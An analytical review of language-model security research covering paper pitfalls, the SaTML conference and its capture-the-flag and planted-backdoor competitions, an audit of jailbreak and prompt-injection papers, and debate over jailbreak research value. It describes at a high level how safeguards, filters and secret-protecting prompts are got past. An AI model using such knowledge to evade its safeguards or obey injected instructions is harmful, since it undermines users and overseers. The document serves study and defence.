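| Surrogate fallacy | Applying results to models that the researchers didn't test | 34 | 5 |
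| Model ambiguity | Giving too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, but this is less serious than it sounds. Model ambiguity alone affects 62 of them, and leaving out a version number makes a result harder to reproduce without making it wrong. It is more worrying that only 15.7% of the problems the reviewers found were discussed in the papers, because readers get no warning of the rest.

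Some judgements were also difficult. The reviewers' average agreement score was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if chance would produce 60% agreement, a score of 0.55 means they agreed 82% of the time. They settled most differences in pairs, and only 25 of 648 ratings went to a larger group.

Reviewers found clear pitfalls at similar rates in papers on the models' own security (20% of possible cases) and papers that use models as tools (22%). They didn't examine papers from machine learning conferences, so the results can't show whether security or machine learning researchers do more careful work. The 72 papers also predate most of the growth in language model research at security conferences, and later papers may be better or worse.

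The team then ran four case studies to see how much the pitfalls can matter. Model ambiguity had a large effect on attack results. The team gave models a secret to protect and tried 16 types of attack, with 1,000 attempts on each model version. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% of the time against another. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore report either figure, and a reader might mistake the difference for progress in attacks or defences.

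Compressing a model to save memory could affect attack success even more. Attacks on one copy of CodeLlama, a small model for writing code, succeeded 19% of the time before compression and between 58% and 70% of the time after it, depending on the compressed version. But compression didn't always make models more vulnerable. Attacks on the most compressed version of one copy of Llama 2 succeeded only 1.6% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the original.

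The data leakage study had mixed results. Adding a fifth of the test data to a model's training data raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. But none of seven widely used models reproduced any item when asked to complete code and developers' notes from a public collection of software vulnerabilities. The reviewers had marked leakage as likely, without direct evidence, in 27 of the 47 papers counted as affected, so the true number may be lower.

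The other two studies concern code. In the first, about half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets were too long for models that can read only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model with that limit or a lower one. In the second, the team trained a small code-writing model on its own output for ten generations, and its code became steadily less like the original examples.

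## New conferences and workshops for trustworthy machine learning

Research on attacking and defending machine learning models has had its own conference since 2023, when the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) was first held. Researchers previously published this work at general security and machine learning conferences or their workshops, and most papers still appear there. Organisers have also started workshops on trustworthy language models at conferences in fields ranging from computer vision to software engineering.

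### SaTML from 2023 to 2026

Nicolas Papernot, a machine learning security researcher at the University of Toronto, co-founded SaTML and chaired its first programme with Patrick McDaniel. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) invited papers in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Authors were due to receive decisions on 15 November, two weeks before the release. SaTML therefore didn't begin as a response to jailbreaks, and its first programme could not include work on ChatGPT.

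One stated aim of the conference was to develop a single scientific community around trustworthy machine learning. Much of that community already existed. Papernot, who chaired the second meeting with Carmela Troncoso, said there that people who had been gathering at workshops and other conferences now had a home (Wyllie, 2024, *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*).

SaTML covers much more than attacks. Its first call for papers also invited work on privacy, fairness, interpretability, data curation and the forensic analysis of models. In 2024 the keynotes were about watermarks for AI-generated content and algorithm auditing, and papers on attacks and defences were mostly on the third day. Counting every SaTML paper as security research would considerably overstate the total.

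| Meeting | Place | Accepted papers | Pages in proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 February 2023 | Raleigh | 40 | 704 |
| 9–11 April 2024 | Toronto | 34 | 740 |
| 9–11 April 2025 | Copenhagen | 47 to 58 (estimate) | 1,026 |
| 23–25 March 2026 | Munich | About 60 (rough estimate) | – |

The 2023 and 2024 paper counts come from dblp's *SaTML 2023* and *SaTML 2024*. The 2025 estimate is based on the length of the proceedings, which IEEE (2025) published in two volumes totaling 1,026 pages. Papers averaged 17.6 pages in 2023 and 21.8 in 2024, so the 2025 proceedings would hold 47 to 58 papers of similar length. The conference therefore probably grew by at least a third in 2025, after shrinking slightly the year before.

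The 2026 figure is less certain. SaTML's *Program* lists 21 papers on the first of three days, which would make 63 in total if the other days were similar. But according to the program, posters for all accepted submissions are numbered from 1 to 123. If SaTML accepted 123 papers, the conference at least doubled in a year. The numbers may instead have been assigned at submission, with gaps for rejected papers. In that case, SaTML received at least 123 submissions and accepted at most about half. The proceedings lists for earlier years include only accepted papers, so they don't give an acceptance rate either.

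### How SaTML reviews papers

SaTML has one submission deadline a year, in September. Two reviewers read each paper without knowing who wrote it. About five weeks after the deadline, the chairs reject papers with no realistic chance of acceptance. The remaining authors then have two weeks to exchange anonymous messages with their reviewers and revise the text.

SaTML's decisions for its 2025 meeting were due 76 days after the submission deadline, and the 2026 timetable in IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* allowed 77 days. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P had longer gaps in their most recent second rounds, at 98 and 116 days. But authors who miss SaTML's deadline must wait a year for the next one, so the average wait for a finished paper may be no shorter than at those conferences.

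*3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, IEEE SaTML's call for papers for its 2025 meeting, gives the publication schedule. Authors submit the final version within a month of acceptance, and IEEE then publishes it online immediately. A paper finished quickly could be formally published in December 2024 and presented in April 2025, so a yearly count could include it under either year.

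The conference accepts surveys and position papers as well as new research. Since at least 2025 it has required survey titles to begin with "SoK:" and position paper titles with "Position:", so both are easy to exclude from a count. They made up four of the 21 papers on the first day in Munich.

### Language model papers at SaTML

This count includes papers from the accepted-paper lists whose titles mention language models or something specific to them, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, in which a model looks up documents before answering). It excludes papers on models that combine language with images.

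| | Papers listed | About language models | Share | Titles with a form of "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| 2024 | 34 | 3 | 9% | 1 |
| 2026, first day | 21 | 5 | 24% | 2 |

The three papers from 2024 are about security flaws in the code that models write, inputs that slow models down, and tracing the sources of a model's answers. Counting a fourth title, on vision-language models, would bring the total to four of the 34 titles, or 12%. None of the 34 mentions jailbreaks, prompt injection or red-teaming, while eight mention privacy or private learning.

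The increase since 2023 is very unlikely to be chance. If the five language model papers were spread at random over the 61 papers from 2023 and the first day of 2026, all five would fall in 2026 only about 0.3% of the time. The increase since 2024 is less certain. If the eight language model papers, three from 2024 and five from 2026, were spread at random over the 55 papers from 2024 and the first day of 2026, at least five would fall in 2026 about 13% of the time.

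Even these odds are generous, because conferences group papers by subject. Three of the five language model papers in Munich were in the same session, and the other two days could have had many more such sessions or none. A full list of the 2026 papers would answer the question.

Counting by title also misses some relevant work. Wyllie describes *ImpNet*, a 2024 paper on hidden backdoors, as applying to both image and language models, but its title mentions neither. Even so, 9% looks low compared with ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where a classifier applied to abstracts labelled roughly 20% of 2024 papers as being about language models. At that point, a conference devoted to trustworthy machine learning was probably publishing a smaller share of papers on language models than the general conferences were.

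SaTML has also added little to the total. Its 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had about 11 to 14 papers on language models, including PAIR, if they made up the same share of papers as on the first day of the Munich meeting. That year, USENIX Security had 25 papers on attacking or protecting language models in its language model sessions alone.

### SaTML's competitions

SaTML's competitions focused on language models before its papers did. In 2024 it held a "capture-the-flag" contest in which teams set up language models to protect a secret and other teams tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Registration was free, and each team received $20 of credit for model use.

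The number of teams depends on what counts as taking part:

| Stage of the contest | Number |
|---|---|
| Teams registered | 163 |
| Teams that submitted a defence | 39 |
| Defences submitted | 72 |
| Defences accepted after a test of usefulness | 44 |
| Teams that attempted attacks | 65 |
| Teams that broke at least one defence | 35 |
| Attack chats | 137,063 |
| Chats that extracted a secret | 5,461 |

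Only 4% of the chats succeeded, but teams broke every defence at least once. The usefulness test excluded defences that worked by making the model refuse everything.

Counting attacks raises the same problem of duplicates as counting papers. The 137,063 chats begin with only 40,878 different messages, or 6,402 if messages with the same first 20 characters are counted as one. Many teams evidently reused a template against several defences or changed it slightly between attempts. The number of distinct attacks is therefore far below 137,063, but probably above 6,402, since two messages can start the same way and then diverge.

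The attacks in this contest were arguably closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, since each defending team had configured its model to refuse to reveal the secret. Debenedetti and colleagues call them prompt injection attacks, as many researchers would, but the attackers typed directly into the chat, so the label doesn't quite fit if prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads.

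The contest produced a public dataset of all the chats and accepted defences, software for running similar contests, and the report. Together, these add one paper to a count of preprints. The report has 21 authors, most of whom appear to have been on winning teams.

A second contest in 2024 asked teams to find secret phrases that the organisers had planted in five models by tampering with their training. The contest offered $7,000 in prizes and received 12 valid submissions, according to *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). The organisers released the models and data. The report's full title includes "Jailbreak Backdoors", so a keyword search would count it as a jailbreak paper, but Iyer and colleagues' rules would exclude it.

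SaTML's 2025 competitions included an email-based prompt injection challenge. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues published the resulting dataset in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), two months after the Copenhagen meeting. Three of the 25 authors had also worked on the 2024 capture-the-flag report, and 11 were employees of the security companies Trend Micro, SK Shieldus and HiddenLayer.

The first day in Munich had sessions for two more capture-the-flag contests, one on databases designed to protect privacy and one on "agentic" systems, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. The Anti-BAD Challenge also ran as a 2026 competition. Its organisers planned to release models and datasets in November 2025, at the start of a development phase, and again in February 2026 for a test phase.

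### Workshops on language models and security

Workshops on AI and security are much older than SaTML. AISec held its 18th meeting in 2025, so it began in 2008 if it has met every year. Newer workshops tend to have narrower names. R0-FoMo, where PAIR appeared in 2023, was about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* describes a 2024 workshop meant to bring AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and ethics. SoLaR has since also met at COLM, where its *Accepted Papers* include a defence that trains a model to flag its own harmful output.

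A workshop's name is a poor guide to how many of its papers are about jailbreaks. The 2025 ICLR workshop *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* accepted *TEMPEST*, a paper on multi-turn jailbreaking, but its second poster session included *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and a paper on how models write database queries. These are reasonable subjects for a workshop on trust, but it would be a mistake to count all of the workshop's papers as safety or security research.

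Relevant papers can also be hard to spot. A search for "jailbreak" in titles would miss *VisualDAN*, which is included in the T2FM Workshop's *Trust Before Use*, a list from a computer vision conference. "DAN" refers to "Do Anything Now", the best-known family of early ChatGPT jailbreaks.

LLMTrust, a workshop for software engineers, lists only six accepted papers for 2026. One presents a safeguard on a language model's output, and the others include work on path planning and on checking rewritten code.

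Some workshops treat AI mainly as a security tool. NDSS's *Workshop on LLM Assisted Security and Trust Exploration (LAST-X) 2026 Accepted Papers* includes work on using language models to decide which software flaws to fix first. The preface to SPAIML (2025), from a workshop at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), promotes machine learning for detecting attacks in network traffic. Other workshops focus on the models' own weaknesses, such as EurIPS's *Foundations of Language Model Security* and ELLIS's *LLM Safety and Security Workshop*, held four days apart in Copenhagen.

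| Date | Workshop | Host | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2023 | R0-FoMo | NeurIPS | Robustness of foundation models |
| 14 December 2024 | SoLaR | NeurIPS | Socially responsible language models |
| 31 March to 4 April 2025 (conference dates) | SAFE-ML, first meeting | ICST | Secure and verifiable machine learning |
| 2025 | Building Trust | ICLR | Trust in language models and their applications |
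| 17 October 2025 | AISec, 18th meeting | ACM CCS | AI and security |
| 19–23 October 2025 (conference dates) | T2FM Workshop | ICCV | Trustworthy foundation models |
| 26 October 2025 | SPAIML | ECAI | AI for security and privacy |
| 2 December 2025 | LLM Safety and Security | ELLIS UnConference | Safety and security of language models |
| 6 December 2025 | Foundations of Language Model Security | EurIPS | Security of language models |
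| 6–7 December 2025 | Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning | EurIPS | Privacy |
| 2026 | LAST-X | NDSS | Language models as security tools |
| 22 May 2026 | SAFE-ML, second meeting | ICST | Secure and verifiable machine learning |
| 2026 | LLMTrust | FSE | Trust in language models for software engineering |

This is a selection that favours recent workshops, so the number of rows per year doesn't show how quickly such meetings multiplied.

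### The wording of calls for papers

IEEE SaTML's 2026 call for papers, *Fourth IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists nearly the same topics as the call from 2022. Both lists include new attacks, defences, verification, privacy and forensic analysis. Neither mentions adversarial examples, language models or agents.

The 2025 call mentions language models only to explain how authors may use them when preparing papers. Broad headings such as "novel attacks on machine learning" cover jailbreaks as well as altered photographs, so the organisers had no need to change them. The conference had run two contests on language models by April 2024, but searching these calls for "language model" would not reveal its interest in the subject.

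The newer workshops follow the expected order more closely, at least for the last two steps. Several of those founded since 2023 have "foundation models" or "language models" in their names, and by late 2025 agents were appearing in programmes and descriptions too. AISec had a keynote on securing AI agents that October. The description of the ELLIS workshop in December gives models' "increasingly agentic behaviour" as one reason that threats are growing. That month's privacy workshop at EurIPS listed interacting agents and language models as a single topic, alongside older subjects such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a model reveals about any one person's data.

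This is only modest evidence of a change in the field's vocabulary. Organisers of new workshops have to distinguish them from existing ones, so they are likely to choose fashionable subjects. Comparing successive calls for papers from the same workshop would be a better test. AISec's would be the most useful because they go back well before ChatGPT. SaTML is the only series here with calls from both before and after ChatGPT, and its topics barely changed.

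### What workshops do for a fast-moving field

Workshops give authors an early response to their work. The timetables of three of them allowed about three weeks for review, compared with 11 at SaTML:

| | Submission to decision | Submission to meeting |
|---|---|---|
| R0-FoMo, 2023 | 20 days | 69 days |
| Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning, 2025 | 21 days | 57 days |
| SAFE-ML, 2026 | 21 days | 77 days |
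| SaTML, 2025 | 76 days | 194 days |

Researchers can therefore present a new attack at a workshop while the models it works on are still in use, and hear objections before they write the full paper. The privacy workshop invited work in progress.

SaTML doesn't accept papers that overlap substantially with published ones, but it counts a workshop paper as published only if the workshop publishes proceedings. PAIR could therefore be published at SaTML after appearing at R0-FoMo, a non-archival workshop.

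Other workshops do publish proceedings. SAFE-ML's accepted papers appear in IEEE's digital library, and LLMTrust's appear in ACM's. SaTML would normally reject a paper already published at either. A count can't treat all workshop papers alike, because those from workshops without proceedings are likely to appear again at a conference or in a journal, while those published in proceedings are more often the final version.

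The ELLIS workshop accepted posters only on work that another venue had already accepted, so including them in the total would count those papers at least twice.

Papers that appear at more than one workshop are hard to detect when their titles change. SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 includes a talk titled *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. The *Long Papers* list from a workshop on multimodal models includes *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* These are probably two versions of one paper, since the first title is an answer to the question in the second.

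Software that compares only titles could easily miss the connection. The two titles score about 0.4 on the similarity measure that Barbieri and colleagues used, below their cut-off of 0.55. Lowering the cut-off enough to catch this pair would also match many unrelated papers, because words such as "jailbreaks", "language" and "models" are common in this field. Comparing author lists or abstracts as well would work better.

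### New work or a new label

Most of the evidence on papers suggests that new venues gave existing research another place to appear rather than adding to the research people did. Papernot described SaTML as a home for a community that was already meeting, and PAIR had been public for nearly a year when submissions for SaTML 2025 closed.

The people involved were often already in the field. Edoardo Debenedetti had a paper on image models at the first SaTML and helped run the language model contest a year later. Lea Schönherr moved from studying attacks on speech recognition in 2023 to flaws in code-writing models in 2024, and co-wrote the contest report. Alexander Robey, who co-wrote PAIR, had a paper on certified robustness (robustness with a mathematical guarantee) at the first meeting. Four of the five organisers of the EurIPS workshop on language model security had worked on reports from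 SaTML's competitions.

A jailbreak paper is new work even if its author used to study photographs. But these careers suggest that established researchers were changing subject, and they might well have done so without a new conference. A few careers can't show how common this was, and researchers who appear repeatedly are easier to notice than those who published a single paper and left.

The competitions are the best evidence that a venue led to new work. Without the 2024 contest, the 44 accepted defences and 137,063 attack chats would almost certainly not exist in that form. The prizes, free credits and opposing teams gave people a reason to produce them. The five models with planted backdoors, which the organisers trained for competition, would almost certainly not exist otherwise either. The contest also seems to have led a number of contestants to become authors. Paper counts capture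 very little of this.

Papers posted as preprints before May 2022 can't have been written because of SaTML's first call for papers, so their share of the 40 papers from 2023 would give a minimum for work that already existed. This test is less useful for later meetings, because researchers knew that another deadline was coming. It would also help to know whether most rejected papers soon appeared at other conferences, since that would mean SaTML was mainly changing where research was published.

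SaTML's chairs may already hold the most direct evidence of how many papers were written for the conference. Authors whose paper was rejected from another conference must attach the earlier reviews and explain how they responded. If 70 out of 100 submissions included earlier reviews, at most 30 could have been written to be submitted to SaTML first. A low number of submissions with reviews would be harder to interpret, since some papers submitted first to SaTML would have gone to USENIX Security or NeurIPS if SaTML hadn't existed.

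## What the attack papers study and how much of it is new

Counting papers gives a new kind of attack the same weight as a slight variation on an old one. To tell them apart, one has to know which attacks each paper contains and where they came from. Iyer and colleagues recorded this for their 932 arXiv papers in an audit published in May 2026. Earlier surveys had covered 50 to 150 papers each. The audit has the best available figures on what the papers study, although its rate of new attacks is easy to misread.

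### How the audit counted attacks

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, listed the attacks in each paper. Its instructions excluded defences, attacks on training and broad labels such as "adversarial attacks". The model marked an attack as new if the paper presented it as its own contribution, and as old if the paper cited it or treated it as a known technique. Nobody judged how much the attacks marked as new differed from earlier ones.

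Gemini found 6,366 mentions of attacks. Iyer and colleagues then merged different names for the same attack, using more than 50 groups of names they had compiled by hand. GCG had the most names, 29, and AutoDAN, another automated attack, had 11 across 259 papers. After merging, 2,521 distinct attacks remained.

The team sorted these using a list of 507 types. Few attack names matched the list, so Gemini made 95% of the decisions by reading descriptions. The team dropped 161 attacks that fitted no type. Of the 507 types, 401 had at least one attack. The other 106 are threats that the team took from the security literature or worked out itself, and no paper in the collection mentions them.

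Experts checked 200 of Gemini's sorting decisions and accepted 184, or 92%. Twelve of the 16 errors were in the right broad category. The 92% doesn't measure whether Gemini correctly identified new attacks, and it depends on how strict the expert was. When two experts separately checked 115 attacks, they chose the same type for 70% of them. One accepted 92% of Gemini's choices and the other accepted 72%, mostly because the stricter expert wanted a more specific type.

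Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, sorted the same 200 attacks and agreed with Gemini on the attacker's target 94.5% of the time, but on the exact type only 63% of the time. The audit's figures on targets, the broader classification, are therefore more reliable than its counts of individual types.

### What the attacks target

The audit puts attacks into five categories, plus a sixth for methods of generating them. The last column below divides the new attacks by the distinct ones:

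| Category | Papers | Mentions | Distinct attacks | New attacks | New share of mentions | New share of distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 | 2,869 | 1,350 | 628 | 21.9% | 47% |
| Prompt injection | 192 | 472 | 267 | 148 | 31.4% | 55% |
| Information disclosure | 55 | 101 | 84 | 40 | 39.6% | 48% |
| Service disruption | 49 | 134 | 103 | 46 | 34.3% | 45% |
| Interference with text generation | 44 | 82 | 62 | 34 | 41.5% | 55% |
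| Methods for generating attacks | 606 | 2,465 | 492 | 270 | 11.0% | 55% |

A paper can appear in several rows, and the 712 include papers that only cite a jailbreak. The jailbreaking category is also broader than usual because 36 of its 316 types involve getting a model to take unauthorised actions.

The 11.0% in the last row is weak evidence for Iyer and colleagues' conclusion that research on generating attacks has moved from discovery to refinement. Papers mention each attack-generation method five times on average, compared with about twice for each jailbreak. GCG and a few others appear in hundreds of papers as standard comparisons, which lowers the share of mentions that go to new methods. New attacks make up a larger share of distinct attacks here than in jailbreaking.

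The audit also sorts attacks by target. For the two largest groups, it classifies an attack as one on safety training if it succeeds when the model produces harmful text, and as hijacking a system or tool if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as sending a file.

Attacks on safety training fell from 92% of distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, while hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. The remaining attacks, which extract information or disrupt a service, rose from about 3% to 10%. The number of attacks grew in all four groups.

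Sorting errors probably don't explain the shift, since Gemini and Claude disagreed about whether an attack targeted safety training or was a hijacking in only 6 of the 200 test cases. About as many paper titles named prompt injection as jailbreaks in August 2026, which also suggests that interest has spread beyond jailbreaks. The audit's totals reflect such a change more slowly because recent papers still cite old jailbreaks.

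The audit mainly examines how well public benchmarks cover these attacks, which it divides into 24 groups by target and by the kind of defence they get around. Three major benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most six of the groups, and three others add none. None of the six measures service disruption. However, the covered groups contain about 80% of the attack types, so the benchmarks miss relatively little of what researchers have studied.

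### The rate of new attacks

The half-yearly figures below come from the audit's appendix, except those in the last two columns, which are its totals divided by the number of papers. The table leaves out the 69 papers in which Gemini found no attack.

| Period | Papers | Mentions | New attacks | New share of mentions | New attacks per paper | Mentions per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 | 7.0 |
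| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 | 7.9 |
| January–June 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| Total | 863 | 6,366 | 1,173 | 18.4% | 1.4 | 7.4 |

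The rate fell from 26.9% in late 2023 to 14.7% in late 2024, then rose in every half-year after that. Iyer and colleagues describe the 26.9% as a peak, after which the rate settled at around 18%, but 18% is roughly the average for the whole period, not a level at which the rate held steady. They leave aside the 52.4% from early 2023, which is reasonable because it comes from three papers.

The denominator of the 18% figure includes every citation of an old attack, so the figure can't show that about a fifth of newly reported attacks are real additions to the team's list of types, as the team also concludes. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four old ones has a rate of 20%. With five more comparisons, the rate would fall to 10%, although the paper would be just as original and probably more thorough.

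The number of new attacks authors claim per paper is a better guide than the share of attacks that are new, and it has stayed between 1.2 and 1.6 since late 2023 as the literature has grown. Roughly half of the share's fall from 26.9% to 14.7% came from papers mentioning more attacks, and slightly more than half of its later recovery came from papers mentioning fewer.

Some of those claims are wrong. Cross-checks flagged 76 entries, and the team rejected 33 of them after reading the evidence. Fifteen were generic labels and five were attacks that earlier papers had already described. That left 1,133 distinct attacks marked as new. The true number may be lower, because the checks could catch a false claim only if another source contradicted it.

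Gemini tends to miss lesser-known attacks, which could bias the rate the other way. But the check that found this covered only 13 papers, and the missed attacks were ones the papers cited rather than their main contributions. A growing number of omissions would also be hard to reconcile with the rising rate since late 2024.

### Limits of the collection

The audit's papers all come from Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, which has no published rule for inclusion. The database listed 985 entries on 9 September 2026, only 53 more than the audit used. The audit's reference list gives 10 April as the date the team accessed the database. If the team collected the papers then, the 259 from early 2026 appeared in just over three months, yet they outnumber those from the second half of 2025.

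Promptfoo probably added papers at an uneven pace, unless it also removed many older entries. Research is unlikely to have surged until April and then almost stopped. The company now says that new papers wait for a person to approve them, so the total depends partly on how quickly its staff work. The audit's half-yearly paper counts are therefore a poor measure of growth.

The mix of papers in the database may have changed too. Of the 69 papers without an attack in scope, 46 are from early 2026. Papers of this kind make up 15% of that period's papers, compared with 4% of earlier ones.

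To see how much the collection missed, Iyer and colleagues compared it with the references of an independent survey on AI agents. The survey cited 26 attack papers that belonged in the collection, which contained eight of them (31%). If the collection held the same share of all attack papers on arXiv, its 863 papers would imply a total of about 2,800. Because the sample is small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,700 to 5,200. Coverage of ordinary jailbreak papers may also differ from coverage of work on agents.

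The 18 missing papers matter less for the list of types. Every technique in them was already on the list because other papers in the collection had cited it.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a curated set of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, close to the audit's 239 attack papers up to the end of 2024, though the two sets could have few papers in common. It also cites a figure of more than 200 catalogued attacks, about a twelfth of the audit's 2,521. The audit includes later papers and attacks other than jailbreaks, but much of the gap probably comes from how finely each source distinguishes between attacks.

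The audit's four authors all work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Their finding that public benchmarks miss many threats suits a company that sells protection against them. The company has less reason to favour any particular rate of new attacks, and the team has released its records and code for others to check.

### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), published on the ICLR conference's blog track, Javier Rando argues that most jailbreak papers no longer teach the field much. Rando, who helped run two of SaTML's 2024 competitions, credits early papers with showing that safeguards were easy to get around. He also considers GCG and the first attacks that used other language models fundamentally new.

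Rando complains that researchers have since turned jailbreaking into a contest like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. A typical paper attacks a model already known to be vulnerable and reports a success rate 5% higher than before, without revealing a new weakness. Researchers themselves seem to have little use for these improvements, since they still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors.

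In the post, Rando compares this with research on buffer overflows, a common flaw in how programs handle memory. The influential work that followed the classic paper on the subject found fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw, or ways to defend against it. Security researchers did not write hundreds more papers about similar attacks. Rando suggests that a main-conference jailbreak paper should break a defence that others believe is robust, avoid repeating known weaknesses, and examine new kinds of system or attacker. Rando also suggests that researchers not work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

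Rando gives examples but no count, so "most" is a judgement. The audit allows a rough test. It includes about 1,092 attacks that their authors presented as new and that fitted a type, and these fall into at most 401 types. Each type can have only one first attack, so at least 63% of the 1,092 were further examples of a type that already had one.

For example, the type that includes GCG contains 67 distinct attacks, and papers in the collection introduced 27 of them as new. Papers still mention GCG more than any other attack, which fits Rando's remark about its successors.

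This supports "most" only if the audit's types match what Rando would call a weakness. Sixty types contain ten or more attacks each, and the team recommends splitting the largest because they combine different techniques. Splitting them would make more attacks count as the first of their type. A later attack of the same type also isn't necessarily trivial, since it might break a defence that had withstood the others.

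The growth in research on hijacking attacks is more encouraging. Rando recommended work on agents, and a larger share of new research is now about them. This shift probably began before the post appeared in 2025, since the audit shows a gradual change from late 2023 onwards. Models that use tools also became common over the same period, which would have drawn researchers to agents anyway.

### Replies to Rando

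The version on ICLR Blogposts includes three replies Rando had collected from colleagues. In one, a colleague says reviewers should share the responsibility, because researchers can't easily judge the impact of their own work and tend to think their paper is the one worth writing. Rando agrees, but thinks posts like his encourage people to reflect, and suggests discussing a project with outsiders before starting it.

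Research from 2026 suggests that success rates are not much help in judging impact either. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked ten categories of attack by how often each succeeded against an undefended Llama 3 8B model, and again by how much safer the model became when they built a defence from examples of that category alone.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.215, where 1 would mean an identical order. The most successful category ranked seventh for usefulness to defenders, while role-play attacks, which never succeeded against the undefended model, ranked second. With ten categories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the result rules out little besides a very close match.

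The role-play result seems to conflict with the view of Rando, who gives new role-play jailbreaks as the most common example of unhelpful work. But the result concerns role-play attacks as a category, and a defender who already has plenty of examples may gain nothing from one more.

Zhou and colleagues account for such overlap with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group:

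φ(a) = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {a}) − v(P)]

Here n is the number of attacks, v is the safety benefit from a set of attacks, and P is the set that defenders have used before adding attack a. The sum covers all n! orders in which they could add the attacks. Suppose attacks A and B expose the same weakness, so using either or both gives a benefit of 0.4. Attack C exposes a different weakness and always adds 0.2. A adds 0.4 when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after, so it adds 0.2 on average, as does B. All three attacks therefore have the same value, although C gives half the benefit of A or B when tested alone.

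A second group of colleagues told Rando that incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would rather newcomers learn on more promising problems. The audit can't settle this because it doesn't track authors or what they did next.

Automation may weaken the argument for incremental papers. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning earlier work, and rarely produced new ideas. If software can make such improvements, human researchers add less by making them, and papers that report them take less work to produce. But defenders could use the same software to test their systems more thoroughly.

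*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still calls for new red-teaming methods because existing ones regularly miss failures before a model is released. That call is compatible with Rando's view if the new methods find different failures, but it is a reason not to discourage attack research in general.

The remaining reply is that deployed systems are becoming more robust. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute's team needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The team has still found a way around the safeguards of every model it has tried.

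The improvement is also uneven. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the progress mainly to companies' targeted investment, such as separate filters and extra training, rather than to more capable models. Davies acknowledges that attack time is a rough measure. It depends on the team's skill and on which attacks it already knows, and the 10-minute result came from an attack that was already public.

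*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that attackers can consistently get past safeguards but now have to work much harder. It cites the same institute for the increase in effort, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

Rando accepts that systems have become harder to break in practice, but attributes most of this to closed products with many components. Users are safer as a result, yet outsiders find it harder to tell whether anyone has solved the underlying problem. Davies's explanation is similar, since the filters Davies mentions are among those components.

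*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) found that nearly all the jailbreaks tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, and suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. A company running a single filter might catch far fewer, and a strict filter may also block harmless requests. Even so, a small gain against an unfiltered model may matter little for a deployed product, which supports Rando's advice to test attacks on systems with serious defences.

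### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue more broadly in *Position* (preprint 2025, ICML 2026) that robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field turned to language models. They also argue that another decade of work could produce little progress.

In the standard image problem, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and succeeds if the model gives the wrong label. Both conditions are easy to check. A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may write, so two papers can reasonably set different rules.

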